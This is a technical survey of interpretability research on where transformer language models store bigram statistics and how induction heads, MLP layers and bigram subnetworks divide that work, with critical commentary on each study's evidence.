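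Storing the shared bigrams in the weights helps a model predict the text, but it has to get the trigger's successor from the sequence itself, where the successor becomes predictable the second time the trigger occurs. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted these repeated successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and with 95% accuracy when the triggers also varied between sequences. A one-layer transformer was only about 55% accurate.

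The two-layer model solves the task with an induction head, a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had described in 2021. Suppose the text is "eat dumplings", then some other words, then "eat" again:

1. At "dumplings", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "eat" and writes a copy of it into the residual stream. The copy points in a different direction from the ordinary embedding of "eat", so later layers can distinguish "comes after 'eat'" from "is 'eat'".
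2. At the second "eat", a head in the second layer has a query that matches this copy, so it attends to "dumplings".
3. The OV circuit of the second-layer head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to, here "dumplings".

Neither head stores how often "dumplings" follows "eat". In a one-layer model, the key at "dumplings" contains nothing about "eat", so the head cannot use "eat" to find "dumplings". The 55% probably comes from cruder cues, such as a character occurring unusually often in the sequence.

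If the triggers never change, the second-layer head becomes active only after those characters, so its QK circuit has stored a list of triggers. If the triggers vary, the head responds to every repeated character, and the copied character competes with the shared bigrams in the model's prediction. Bietti and colleagues found that the model often favored the copied character, except when that character was already among the most likely successors in the shared table.

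### Which matrix stores the shared bigrams

To see where each part of the solution is stored, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model and trained only four of its matrices. They left the embeddings and the other value and output matrices at random values.

| Matrix | What it learns |
|---|---|
| MLP layer after the second head (a single linear matrix) | The shared bigram table |
| Output matrix of the second-layer head | To raise the logit of the attended token |
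| Key matrix of the second-layer head | To match the current token with its copy |
| Key matrix of the first-layer head | To match each position with the one before |

In the intended solution, the MLP matrix adds log P(c | b) to the score of character c after character b. To check this, the researchers compared predictions from the MLP matrix alone with the true bigram table. The difference shrank quickly early in training, well before the induction head worked.

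A separate experiment examined the order in which the parts of the induction head develop. The researchers removed the MLP matrix, trained only on the repeated outputs, and froze different matrices for the first 300 steps. The output matrix could learn while attention was still spread evenly over the text, because the right answer always occurs somewhere in it. The key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had made progress. The matching head was then easier to learn than the previous-token head. The previous-token head learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones, because it only has to mark one earlier occurrence of each trigger, and there is usually one near the start.

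So the model learns shared bigrams before previous-token attention. The evidence about where it stores them is weaker. With random embeddings, the direct path could not store anything, and of the matrices that could learn, only the MLP matrix always received the current token. Bietti and colleagues had included that matrix because they thought it would plausibly learn the shared bigrams. The experiment therefore shows that an MLP matrix readily stores a bigram table if the direct path can't. They report similar results with more standard architectures, in which it is harder to tell what each matrix does.

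The MLP matrix stored a nearly perfect bigram table for a while, then drifted slightly away from it later in training. By then its input also contained the induction head's output, which the matrix may have used to select between the bigram prediction and the induction head's prediction.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) follows up on how the two predictions combine. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an MLP layer that stores log-probabilities can only lower scores. For example, if "lunch" follows "eat" 50% of the time and "dumplings" 1% of the time, their scores are −0.7 and −4.6. An induction head has to add 3.9 to the score for "dumplings" to make the two words equally likely. Since a softmax depends only on differences between scores, lowering every other word's score has the same effect as raising the score for "lunch", so describing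 this as suppression is partly a choice of wording. A strong stored bigram can outweigh a working induction head, so a wrong prediction doesn't show that the head is missing.

### Counting transitions in the text

Each trigger in that task has only one successor per sequence, so finding one earlier example is enough. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* studies a task that requires counting. Each sequence comes from its own Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, with two or three states. Stored bigrams don't help because the transition probabilities are drawn independently for each sequence.

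Suppose state 2 has occurred six times before, followed four times by state 1 and twice by state 3. If all tables are equally likely in advance, the best estimate adds one to each count:

P(next = j | current = i) = (times j followed i + 1) / (times i occurred before + number of states)

This gives 5/9 for state 1, 1/9 for state 2 and 3/9 for state 3. A statistical induction head approximates these probabilities by attending equally to the six positions that follow an earlier 2. Four of these positions contain a 1 and two contain a 3, so the head gives 4/6 for state 1 and 2/6 for state 3. The two estimates converge as the text gets longer.

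Two-layer attention-only models trained on this task came close to the best possible loss, and their attention matched the mechanism, but one-layer models failed. The two-layer models learned in distinct stages. They first predicted all states equally, then used the unigram frequencies of the text, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to its bigram frequencies. The unigram stage seems to slow learning, since models trained on chains in which unigram frequencies carried no information learned faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

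These results from February 2024 partly confirm the earlier finding that the second layer learns first. The gradients in a simplified model show this clearly, but the researchers call the evidence from their full transformers less clear. The first layer also temporarily attended more to all odd offsets (1, 3, 5 and so on), although only offset 1 is useful. Attention to a particular offset can thus be a by-product of training, and this may also be true when a head in a large model attends to a token hundreds of places back.

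With three heads per layer, the models also learned chains in which the next state depends on the last two. They learned unigrams first, then bigrams, then trigrams. Models with a single head per layer learned bigrams but never trigrams.

### Heads that match longer sequences

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a way of matching two tokens that uses more layers instead. Each training text contains 10 to 20 strings from a new artificial language, generated by a random finite-state machine with 4 to 12 states. To predict the next symbol, the model must infer the language's patterns from the text.

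In an eight-layer model with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attend to the previous token. After layer 2, the vector at each position contains information about the previous token, so the layer-3 head can get information from two places back by attending one place back. The head in layer 5 attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", the head attends to "C". Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head.

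Attention maps alone don't show that the model predicts by counting, so the researchers also measured the total variation distance between its predictions and those of simpler methods. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a trigram model that counts in the text and 0.36 from the true language. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only the text's unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies. A two-layer transformer was closer to the bigram model (0.20) than to the trigram model (0.25).

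They then built n-gram heads by hand, with a fixed matching rule and a learned transformation of the tokens it finds, and added them to models with 340 million parameters. This lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal) on natural text by up to 6.7%. Counting in context evidently helps with real language, but the gain also suggests that models of this size don't do it fully on their own.

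### A generic word competes with the right answer

After "John gave a book to", a model might predict "the", because "the" often follows "to". If the text has mentioned Mary, "Mary" may be a better prediction. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) created an artificial task in which these two kinds of prediction compete.

Their data resemble those of Bietti and colleagues, with one trigger q and an added generic token τ that is the same in all sequences. For each sequence, the researchers draw a correct output y. What follows the trigger is then random:

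P(y after q) = 1 − α, P(τ after q) = α

The sequence ends with q, and the model has to predict the next token. With α = 0.5, y and τ are equally likely. The model can predict τ from a stored association alone, but it needs the earlier text to predict y.

The two-layer model had an MLP in each layer and embeddings fixed at random values. It learned to predict the generic token τ within very few steps and the correct token y only later. After training, it gave τ a probability of about 0.5, matching the training data. Removing the second MLP raised the probability of y to about 0.98, because that MLP had stored τ while attention supplied y.

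The second-layer head also learned to attend to positions where y followed the trigger and to ignore those where τ did. A model first trained without noise attended to every token after a trigger, but it stopped attending to τ once the researchers continued training it with noise. For a simplified model with unlimited data, they prove that after the MLP layer has learned τ, the next gradient step makes attention favour y over τ.

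It is less certain that the stored association is a bigram. The model makes its prediction only after the trigger, so it could do equally well by always favoring τ, which would mean storing a unigram frequency. The paper includes a version with several triggers, but this would separate the two explanations only if different triggers had different generic tokens, or if the model also made predictions after other tokens.

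### Why the MLP layer learns it first

Chen and colleagues explain the division of labour by the noise in the gradients. They analyse one training step on m sequences of length T with a vocabulary of N ordinary tokens, starting from weights of zero. The margin is the amount by which the score of τ exceeds that of any other token. Leaving out logarithms and constants, they prove

margin from the MLP layer ≈ η_F α, with an error of order η_F / √m

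margin from attention ≈ η_V α / N, with an error of order η_V [ √((1/(TN) + 1/N²) / m) + 1/m ]

Here η_F and η_V are the learning rates of the MLP and value matrices. They differ because the MLP layer's input always contains the trigger's own embedding, while the value matrix receives an average over the whole sequence, since attention is still uniform at this point. Each token has a share of about 1/N in that average, and the mixture varies between sequences.

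A learning rate N times larger would make up for the weaker signal, but it would also multiply the error, which would then include a term of N/m. Attention therefore needs many more sequences than there are tokens in the vocabulary, while the number the MLP layer needs hardly depends on vocabulary size.

The proof applies before any attention head has become positional. If a head already attended to its own position, it would receive the current token as cleanly as the MLP layer does, and the MLP layer would lose its advantage in the proof. The proof also leaves out the direct path, because the embeddings are fixed. Im and colleagues allowed the output matrix to change in their analysis of the first training steps, and they located the bigram table in the direct path.

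### What happens without MLP layers

When the model was trained without MLP layers, the value matrix stored both kinds of information. The association with τ occupied only the direction with the smallest non-zero singular value, meaning that the matrix amplifies it least. The correct outputs occupied the other directions. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for two ordinary tokens and α between 0.2 and 0.4. The full matrix learns to predict τ with probability α, but keeping only its strongest direction makes the probability of τ fall towards zero as training continues.

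Attention weights can therefore store a frequent continuation when no other trainable component is available. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* reports a similar result in attention-only models trained on natural text, where six of the sixteen heads are almost entirely devoted to n-grams. The first head of the first layer specialises in phrases with prepositions, such as "Chamber of Commerce" and "plenty of room". These examples come from tracing which token receives the most attention, so they don't measure how much the head contributes to each prediction. "Chamber of Commerce" is longer than a bigram, so the direct path can't store it.

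Together, the experiments suggest that MLP layers store bigrams because they learn them sooner than attention does, and that attention can store some of them if the MLP layers are absent. The results don't support a general rule that attention weights can't store frequencies.

### Reducing the rank of Pythia's MLP matrices

Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in Pythia-1B using LASER, a method Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. LASER replaces a weight matrix with its best lower-rank approximation, which discards the matrix's weak directions. If a large model also stores generic continuations in weak directions of its MLP matrices, LASER should remove them.

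After "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. With a reduced MLP matrix, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. Another test used 100 sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", with random names. After 14,000 training steps, the right name was on average 2.3 times as likely as "the" in the full model and 12.3 times as likely with the reduced matrix.

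Pythia's saved checkpoints show the same order of learning as the artificial task. Between about 10 and 1,000 steps, the model consistently completed the sentences about Mary and John with "the". It began to prefer the right name after about 2,000 steps.

The order is convincing because it appears in an ordinary model trained on ordinary text. The ablation is harder to interpret because "the" is a very common word, so the reduction may have removed a general preference for it instead of the bigrams "in the" and "to the". Measuring how strongly the model predicts "the" after words that rarely precede it would help distinguish the two. Sharma and colleagues had also found that LASER works best in relatively deep layers, where an MLP receives information about many earlier tokens. If the generic continuations there are bigrams, some bigrams are stored far from the early layers.

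Chen and colleagues also tried the method on grade-school maths problems. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the standard eight examples, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3%. Stored associations may interfere less when the prompt gives more guidance, but maths accuracy is only weak evidence about bigrams.

### When a model stores transition tables and when it infers them

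In the task from *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, every sequence has a new transition table, so a model has to infer the table from the sequence itself. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, instead drew K tables before training and reused them throughout. A model can then store all K tables and infer from the sequence which one applies. This requires fewer tokens than counting transitions from scratch, but fails on any table outside the training set.

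They trained two-layer transformers with MLP layers on chains of ten states. Every model first learned to predict from the unigram frequencies of the text. What came next depended on K:

| Number of tables | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It stores the tables |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It infers them at first and stores them later |
| More than about 7,000 | It continues to infer them |

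The boundary at 94 depends on which mechanism develops first. A statistical induction head takes about the same time to form for any K, while storing more tables takes longer. Near the boundary, models that differed only in their random starting weights either stored the tables or formed a statistical induction head, with few in between. In a test of this explanation, slowing the growth of previous-token attention roughly doubled the boundary. Giving the second MLP layer information about which table was in use made storing easier and raised the boundary tenfold.

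The boundary near 7,000 seems to reflect capacity. That figure was extrapolated from how long models took to switch from inferring to storing, and a second method gives about 5,000. In a simplified version of the storage mechanism, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP layer cut the capacity tenfold.

To find out how the models worked, Gibson and colleagues applied mean ablation to one connection between components at a time. Models that infer the table use a statistical induction head. Models that store the tables proceed differently:

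1. The first-layer head attends to the previous state.
2. The first MLP layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
3. The second-layer head spreads its attention widely and averages these vectors, which gives a summary of the whole text.
4. The second MLP layer combines the summary with the current state and produces the next-state probabilities from the matching stored table.

When the researchers replaced one text's summary with the summary of a text from another chain, the model switched to that chain's table. The summary thus selects the table, and the second MLP layer supplies the probabilities.

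Both mechanisms include a previous-token head, so finding one in a trained model doesn't show whether the model stores bigram frequencies or counts them in the text. The second-layer attention is more informative, because it is concentrated on the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current state if the model counts, and spread over the text if it uses stored frequencies.

In Gibson and colleagues' models, attention has to select the stored table, and in the models that infer, much of the induction head's information passes through the first MLP layer. A model whose second head can only attend uniformly still learns to infer new tables without an induction head, if the residual stream is wide enough and the training data varied enough. These results complicate the idea that MLP layers store information while attention does the reasoning.

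The researchers' theory of a simplified attention-only model explains how previous-token attention can begin before the model has a matching head to use it. In a random chain of ten states, the next state is the same as the one before the current state about 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance. A head that attends to the previous state and copies it therefore improves predictions slightly from the start, before it helps to count bigrams. When the researchers removed this tendency to repeat from the data, previous-token attention grew much more slowly at first.

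### Attention by distance in artificial grammars

Markov chains have no structure beyond neighbouring states. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used artificial grammars in which symbols expand into groups of two or three others over several levels, much as a sentence breaks down into phrases and words. The resulting strings contain only three distinct tokens and can be up to 729 tokens long. To predict the next token, a model must track phrases that may have begun hundreds of tokens earlier.

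In models trained with the architecture of GPT-2 small, some attention reportedly depends on the distance between tokens, while the rest links the ends of phrases, even across hundreds of tokens.

To see how far distance alone could go, they also trained models with restricted attention. In one version, attention could depend only on the offset. In another, it couldn't learn at all and simply averaged past tokens over fixed windows of several lengths. On the hardest grammar, the differences between the models' predictions and the true probabilities, measured by KL divergence, were:

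| Attention | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2, learned position embeddings | 0.00455 |
| Fixed averages over several window lengths | 0.00112 |
| Learned, but dependent only on offset | 0.00093 |
| RoPE | 0.00060 |
| Relative positions and tokens | 0.00043 |

The model with fixed averages did better than the original GPT-2. It has no learned QK circuits, so everything it learned about the grammar must be in its other weights. This shows that a model can gather information using attention at several fixed ranges. Attention that also responds to tokens still did better than the fixed averages, by a factor of about two. GPT-2 did poorly because of its position embeddings, a weakness that the now-common RoPE models don't share.

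With three tokens, there are only nine possible bigrams, so these grammars provide no test of where a model stores a large bigram table.

### From 65 characters to 50,000 tokens

The order of learning has held up best. Models learn stored associations before previous-token heads in the artificial tasks of 2023 and 2024, in the attention-only models trained on the Pile and, judging by the word "the", in Pythia-1B. The order changes when the data make stored tables less useful, as in the models with more than 94 tables.

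The two-layer models that store associations do so in the second MLP layer, which isn't an early layer even by the first-quarter convention. In the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, that was the only MLP layer. Chen and colleagues trained both MLP layers, and the second still learned τ. Two-layer models have little depth over which to distribute associations, so this is weak evidence against storage in the early layers of larger models, but it doesn't support the claim either.

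A single small bigram table also fits easily into one matrix. A table for 65 characters has 4,225 entries, and the MLP matrix in the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues has 16,384 (128 × 128). GPT-2 small has far fewer weights than the 2.5 billion entries in its full bigram table, so it has to compress the table and may well divide it among the direct path, several MLP layers and some heads. That division can't be predicted from an experiment in which a single component learns all the bigrams.

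## Bigram predictions inside trained language models

Researchers can search a trained model for a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions on its own, even though they can't choose which component learns the bigrams when the model trains on web text. Chang and Bergen did this for seven released models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and for a retrained copy of GPT-2 small. They define a bigram subnetwork as a subset of a model's weights that reproduces bigram predictions when all other weights are set to zero.

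### Training a mask over frozen weights

Pythia 1B has 805 million weights outside its embeddings, far too many to try subsets one by one. Chang and Bergen used continuous sparsification, a method from 2020 that lets gradient descent choose the subset:

1. **Attach a switch to every weight.** Each weight w gets an extra number m, which starts at 0. The model then runs with w × sigmoid(m / T) in place of w. The sigmoid function gives a value between 0 and 1, so every weight starts at half its trained value.
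2. **Train the switches.** The model reads stretches of 128 tokens of web text, and gradient descent adjusts the m values to bring its predictions closer to those of a bigram table. The original weights stay frozen.
3. **Force a decision.** After each step, the temperature T is a factor of 1.001 smaller. If T starts at 1, a switch with m = 0.05 gives 0.51 at first and 0.999 after 5,000 steps, while one with m = −0.05 falls to 0.001.
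4. **Round off.** Training stops when few switches are still undecided, usually after 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Each value then becomes 0 or 1.

The switches together form the mask, which training adjusts to minimize

loss = cross-entropy between the bigram probabilities and the masked model's probabilities + λ × average mask value

The first term is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The second is the sparsity penalty. Once the switches have settled, the average mask value is the share of weights kept, so with λ = 100, keeping 1% of the weights adds 1 to the loss and keeping 0.17% adds 0.17. With λ = 0, the loss has no penalty for keeping useless weights, and most subnetworks contain about half the model.

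The mask didn't cover the embedding and unembedding matrices or the LayerNorm parameters, so every subnetwork, even an empty one, keeps the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding.

### How few weights are enough

The surprisals of the full models and of their best subnetworks had these correlations with bigram surprisals:

| Model | Full model | Best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
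| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

The correlation stops improving once the subnetwork has roughly 10 million weights, regardless of model size. Much smaller subnetworks reach nearly the same correlation. In Pythia 1B, 1.38 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reach a correlation of 0.959. In GPT-2 large, 0.10% of the weights reach 0.946.

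A correlation of 0.959 means that a straight-line fit to the subnetwork's surprisals explains 92% of the variance in the bigram surprisals. The subnetwork's probabilities could still be wrong, since surprisals exactly double the bigram surprisals would correlate perfectly with them. The correlation also considers only the token that actually came next. Both limitations are minor here, because the mask was trained on the whole distribution and Chang and Bergen found similar patterns when they compared cross-entropies. A unigram baseline would help, because common words have low surprisal in both unigram and bigram tables, so some of the correlation must come from word frequency alone.

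### The first MLP layer and the attention share

At every checkpoint that Chang and Bergen examined, the first MLP layer contains more of the subnetwork than any other part of the model. In Pythia 1B, this layer has only about 4% of the weights that the mask could select. The overall division between MLP and attention layers is less lopsided than it looks, because MLP layers are larger to begin with. At the last checkpoint of Pythia 1B, it is:

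| Weight matrices | Share of the subnetwork | Share of all weights outside the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Attention, value and output | 11.6% | 16.7% |
| Attention, query and key | 6.3% | 16.7% |

The attention matrices together hold 17.9% of the subnetwork's weights, a little over half the share they would have in a random selection. These weights are spread across the heads. The value and output matrices contribute about 160,000 weights, an average of 1,250 for each of the model's 128 heads, out of about a million per head.

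Chang and Bergen suggest two explanations for the attention share. The value and output matrices may store bigram information, much as earlier research found attention weights that link a subject to its attributes. Alternatively, the subnetwork may need these weights to keep its activations in the form the rest of the model normally produces. In that case, attention would help transmit the prediction without storing any frequencies.

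The query and key matrices contribute least, as one would expect for predictions that don't depend on earlier tokens. But without any query or key weights, and leaving bias vectors aside, a head's attention scores would all be equal, so it would spread its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens. In a stretch of 128 tokens, the current token would get about 4% of the attention on average. So if the value and output weights supply bigrams, some of the query and key weights probably have to focus those heads on the current token. Recording the attention patterns inside the subnetwork would show whether the heads attend mostly to that token.

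### Bigrams over the course of training

Early in training on natural text, language models predict much like a bigram table. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tested models from five English training runs on a million unseen tokens. The models produced short, repetitive phrases before longer and more coherent text, and they learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones. The researchers describe training as early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement of predictions for rarer n-grams.

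*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) measures this phase in a two-layer attention-only model. The cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the corpus's bigram frequencies was lowest after about 900 steps, at only 0.3 above the smallest possible value. The model then began learning common sequences of three or more tokens.

When a model stops predicting like a bigram table, it may have lost its stored bigrams or only added other information to them. To find out which, Chang and Bergen trained new masks at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B, and at 21 checkpoints of the retrained GPT-2 small. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks kept improving for more than 2,000 steps after the full model had been most like a bigram table. They peaked at around step 4,000, when 500,000 weights gave an estimated correlation of 0.949. At the final step, 143,000,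 the same number gave 0.919.

The bigrams therefore remain recoverable, but extracting them takes more weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training may partly reuse the weights for more nuanced predictions.

The subnetwork also spreads to more layers late in training, and attention's share of it grows. This is the opposite of what one would expect if attention had originally stored the bigrams. It is consistent with the attention weights helping the subnetwork work with the rest of an increasingly complex model, though some bigrams could also have moved into attention.

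### From the current token to the next

At the input, the residual stream represents the current token, and at the output it must represent a prediction of the next one. Chang and Bergen measured where this change happens by recording the stream after each layer for 128,000 tokens. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from its vectors back to the input embeddings and another forward to the final vectors. A linear map stretches and rotates, and its eigenvalues give the angles of rotation. The median angle shows roughly how far the layer's representation is from the current token or from the prediction.

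In GPT-2 large, the first layer increases the median angle to the input embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduces the angle to the final vectors from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetworks show the same rotation in the first layer. In Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the angle to the input embeddings rises from 0 to 47.0 degrees and the angle to the final vectors falls from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. The rotation is weaker in Pythia 1B's subnetwork, and much weaker in random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model.

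The comparison with random subnetworks is a fairly easy test to pass. A network that predicts bigrams has to turn current-token vectors into next-token vectors somewhere, and the bigram subnetwork has its largest group of weights in the first layer. A random subnetwork makes no useful predictions, so there is no reason to expect a rotation in it. The full model's rotation is better evidence that the first layer normally makes this conversion, because that measurement doesn't depend on the mask.

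### What happens without the subnetwork

To test whether the full model needs its bigram subnetwork, Chang and Bergen removed it and measured the loss on 1.2 million held-out tokens. The loss rose sharply, while removing a random subnetwork with the same distribution across the model had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 large responded to the prompt "This is a sentence that" with only line breaks. The subnetwork alone produced locally plausible nonsense, such as "the best way to be the best to the same time".

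They also trained masks to imitate the full model's predictions instead of a bigram table. They call the results optimal subnetworks because each preserves as much of the model's behaviour as possible with few weights. When the penalty was high enough, these subnetworks resembled the bigram table more closely than they resembled the full model, so predicting bigrams is evidently a good use of a very small number of weights.

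The two subnetworks also share individual weights. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork contains 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the 2.5% expected by chance. The overlap is 61.4% in Pythia 160M, 32.5% in GPT-2 large and 14.3% in GPT-2 small, which is still about seven times the chance level. Although the optimal subnetwork is larger, removing it did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less.

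The damage shows that the model relies on these weights, though not necessarily for bigrams. Under Chang and Bergen's definition, removing a necessary circuit should ideally remove only the target behaviour, but a model that produces nothing but line breaks has lost far more than the ability to predict bigrams.

The random control also doesn't rule out an effect of weight size. It has the right number of weights in each matrix, but the mask's weights may be unusually large, and large weights do more damage when removed. Two masks that both select large weights would also overlap. Repeating both comparisons with random weights of similar magnitude would show whether weight size explains the results.

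### Subnetworks in untrained models

The mask is itself trained on bigrams, so it could supply information that the model never stored. Picking out 1.38 million of 805 million weights takes about 15 million bits. Even in a network of random weights, a mask can keep the weights that happen to push a prediction in the right direction and remove the others.

Chang and Bergen tested this by training masks on models with random weights. They also tried random models with trained embedding and unembedding matrices inserted. The correlations with bigram surprisal, all without a sparsity penalty, were:

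| What the researchers used | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of a random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork of a random model with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings, no other weights | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings joined by a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

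Random layers work about as well as trained ones when the embeddings are trained, so the existence of a bigram subnetwork doesn't show that training stored bigram frequencies in the layers. The embeddings could hold much of the information, and the selected weights could convert it into the right form. A single fitted matrix can do most of that conversion in Pythia 1B. The mask also leaves the unembedding matrix intact, and Im and colleagues found that a matrix in this position learns the bigram table first.

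Chang and Bergen reply that subnetworks of completely random models have lower correlations, so the result isn't arbitrary. This is true, but it doesn't cover the random models with trained embeddings. They also note that the embeddings alone perform poorly, so weights in the layers are still necessary. But a conversion step would be necessary even if it stored no frequencies.

Their better argument is that the subnetworks matter to the trained model. Removing them ruins its predictions, they overlap with the optimal subnetworks, and they reproduce both the first layer's rotation and the pattern of which layers in the full model have similar activations. An accidental combination of weights would be unlikely to pass all of these tests, although the doubts about weight size apply to the first two.

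Without a penalty, the masks could keep about half of the weights, but the sparse mask for Pythia 1B kept only 0.17%. The table does not include an equally sparse mask on random layers with trained embeddings. If such a mask did much worse, that would be good evidence that training had organised the layers for bigram prediction. If it did just as well, we could infer little about what the layers store from the small size of the subnetwork.

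The subnetwork's location should also be interpreted with care, since the first MLP layer dominates even at step 0, before the model has learned anything. Chang and Bergen suggest that this may result inherently from the architecture and the next-token loss, perhaps because gradients are larger in earlier layers. The same tendency could influence which layers the mask's weights come from in a trained model. Comparing each layer's share before and after training would be more informative than looking at the final shares alone.

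Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes a hidden bigram prediction in its early layers and then revises it. Applying the unembedding matrix directly to early activations is an unreliable way to look for such a prediction. Fitting a linear map first has the opposite problem, because the map can produce bigram predictions from the embeddings before any layer has run.

### MLP neurons that respond to one word

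Evidence from individual neurons doesn't depend on a mask. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (September 2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis examined Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A neuron in these models outputs exactly zero when it is inactive, so the tokens that activate it are easy to list.

Some neurons act as detectors for between one and five tokens. To count as a detector, a neuron must be active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears, and those tokens must account for at least 95% of its activity. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of these neurons in the first half of its layers. Together they detect more than 10,000 tokens, but no single layer detects more than about 1,500, and each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers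 did not.

An active neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Multiplying that direction by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on every next-token logit. A neuron that detects "weather" raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", and one that detects "school" raises the logit of "district". These neurons work much like rows of a bigram table, because the current token activates the neuron and the neuron's output weights raise the logits of likely next tokens.

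Over 80% of the detectors also lower the score of the token that activates them. The "weather" neuron, for example, lowers the score of "weather". Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing the current token's identity from the residual stream to make room for the prediction. This suppression also makes sense in a bigram table, because few words immediately follow themselves.

The evidence for likely successors comes from examples rather than a comparison with corpus frequencies, and the researchers didn't remove the neurons to see whether bigram predictions got worse. Still, the examples are more direct evidence than the location of a mask, because the trained output weights connect "weather" with "conditions".

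Token detectors are spread over many layers, whereas Chang and Bergen place the main change to next-token representations in the first. Both results can be right, because the sparsity penalty favors the smallest set of weights that can produce bigrams, while a survey of neurons also includes additional copies and later corrections. The models also differ. In OPT models with at least 13 billion parameters, many detectors appear in the first layer, while in smaller ones the number of detectors rises with depth and then falls.

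Some MLP neurons in the OPT models respond to a token's position, regardless of the text, instead of storing word associations. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons divide the whole range of positions among them. Attention and MLP layers can therefore both process positional information and store token frequencies.

### Attention heads that memorize sequences

A model without MLP layers has to store everything it learns in its attention weights and embeddings. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang et al., ICLR 2025) studies such a model. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each, about 3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

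Wang and colleagues sorted the heads by what they do at the end of training:

| Type of head | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 |
| Induction | 0 | 2 |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, typically three or four, that may have gaps. Examples include "Associated Press", "prevent … from" and pairs of brackets. To identify what a head contributes, the researchers mean-ablated it and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They then used the token the head attended to most to check which kind of pattern best explained each prediction.

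Eleven of the sixteen heads are therefore mainly associated with common sequences. This agrees with the finding by Chen, Bruna and Bietti that value matrices can store a frequent continuation when there is no MLP layer to do it. But most of these sequences are longer than bigrams, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how much of the bigram table the heads store.

The current-token head is the most likely place for stored bigrams. It attends almost entirely to the current position, so its OV table could add directly to the bigram prediction. The head seems to help predict several n-grams, but the researchers say they do not yet fully understand its role. The three other models they trained from different random starting weights also had exactly one such head each. A simple next step would be to compare the head's OV table with the corpus's bigram frequencies.

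### Measuring how much a head has stored

Counting sequences by hand is laborious, so Wang and colleagues also used a general measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient. It is based on how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is less than ε above the trained loss. Then

λ = −log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ], as ε approaches zero

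This λ is unrelated to the sparsity penalty. Suppose the extra loss is w₁² + w₂², where w₁ and w₂ are changes to two weights. The settings with extra loss below ε form a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the extra loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any nearby value, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then shrinks the strip by a factor of √2, so λ = ½. Weights that don't affect the loss add nothing to λ.

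The refined version changes only one head's weights and keeps the others fixed. No one can compute the volume exactly for a real model, so Wang and colleagues estimated λ by adding random disturbances to the head's weights and measuring the average rise in loss. They warn that the theory assumes a minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training has probably not reached. They trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

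Heads that memorize many sequences should need more precisely tuned weights than heads that follow a simple rule such as copying. In the second layer, multigram heads tend to score higher on this measure than induction heads. Among multigram heads, the final score also rises with the number of sequences attributed to the head, with an r² of 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second. These figures are suggestive at best because they come from only five and six heads. The measure also doesn't show what kind of information a head has stored, so the researchers needed the ablations as well.

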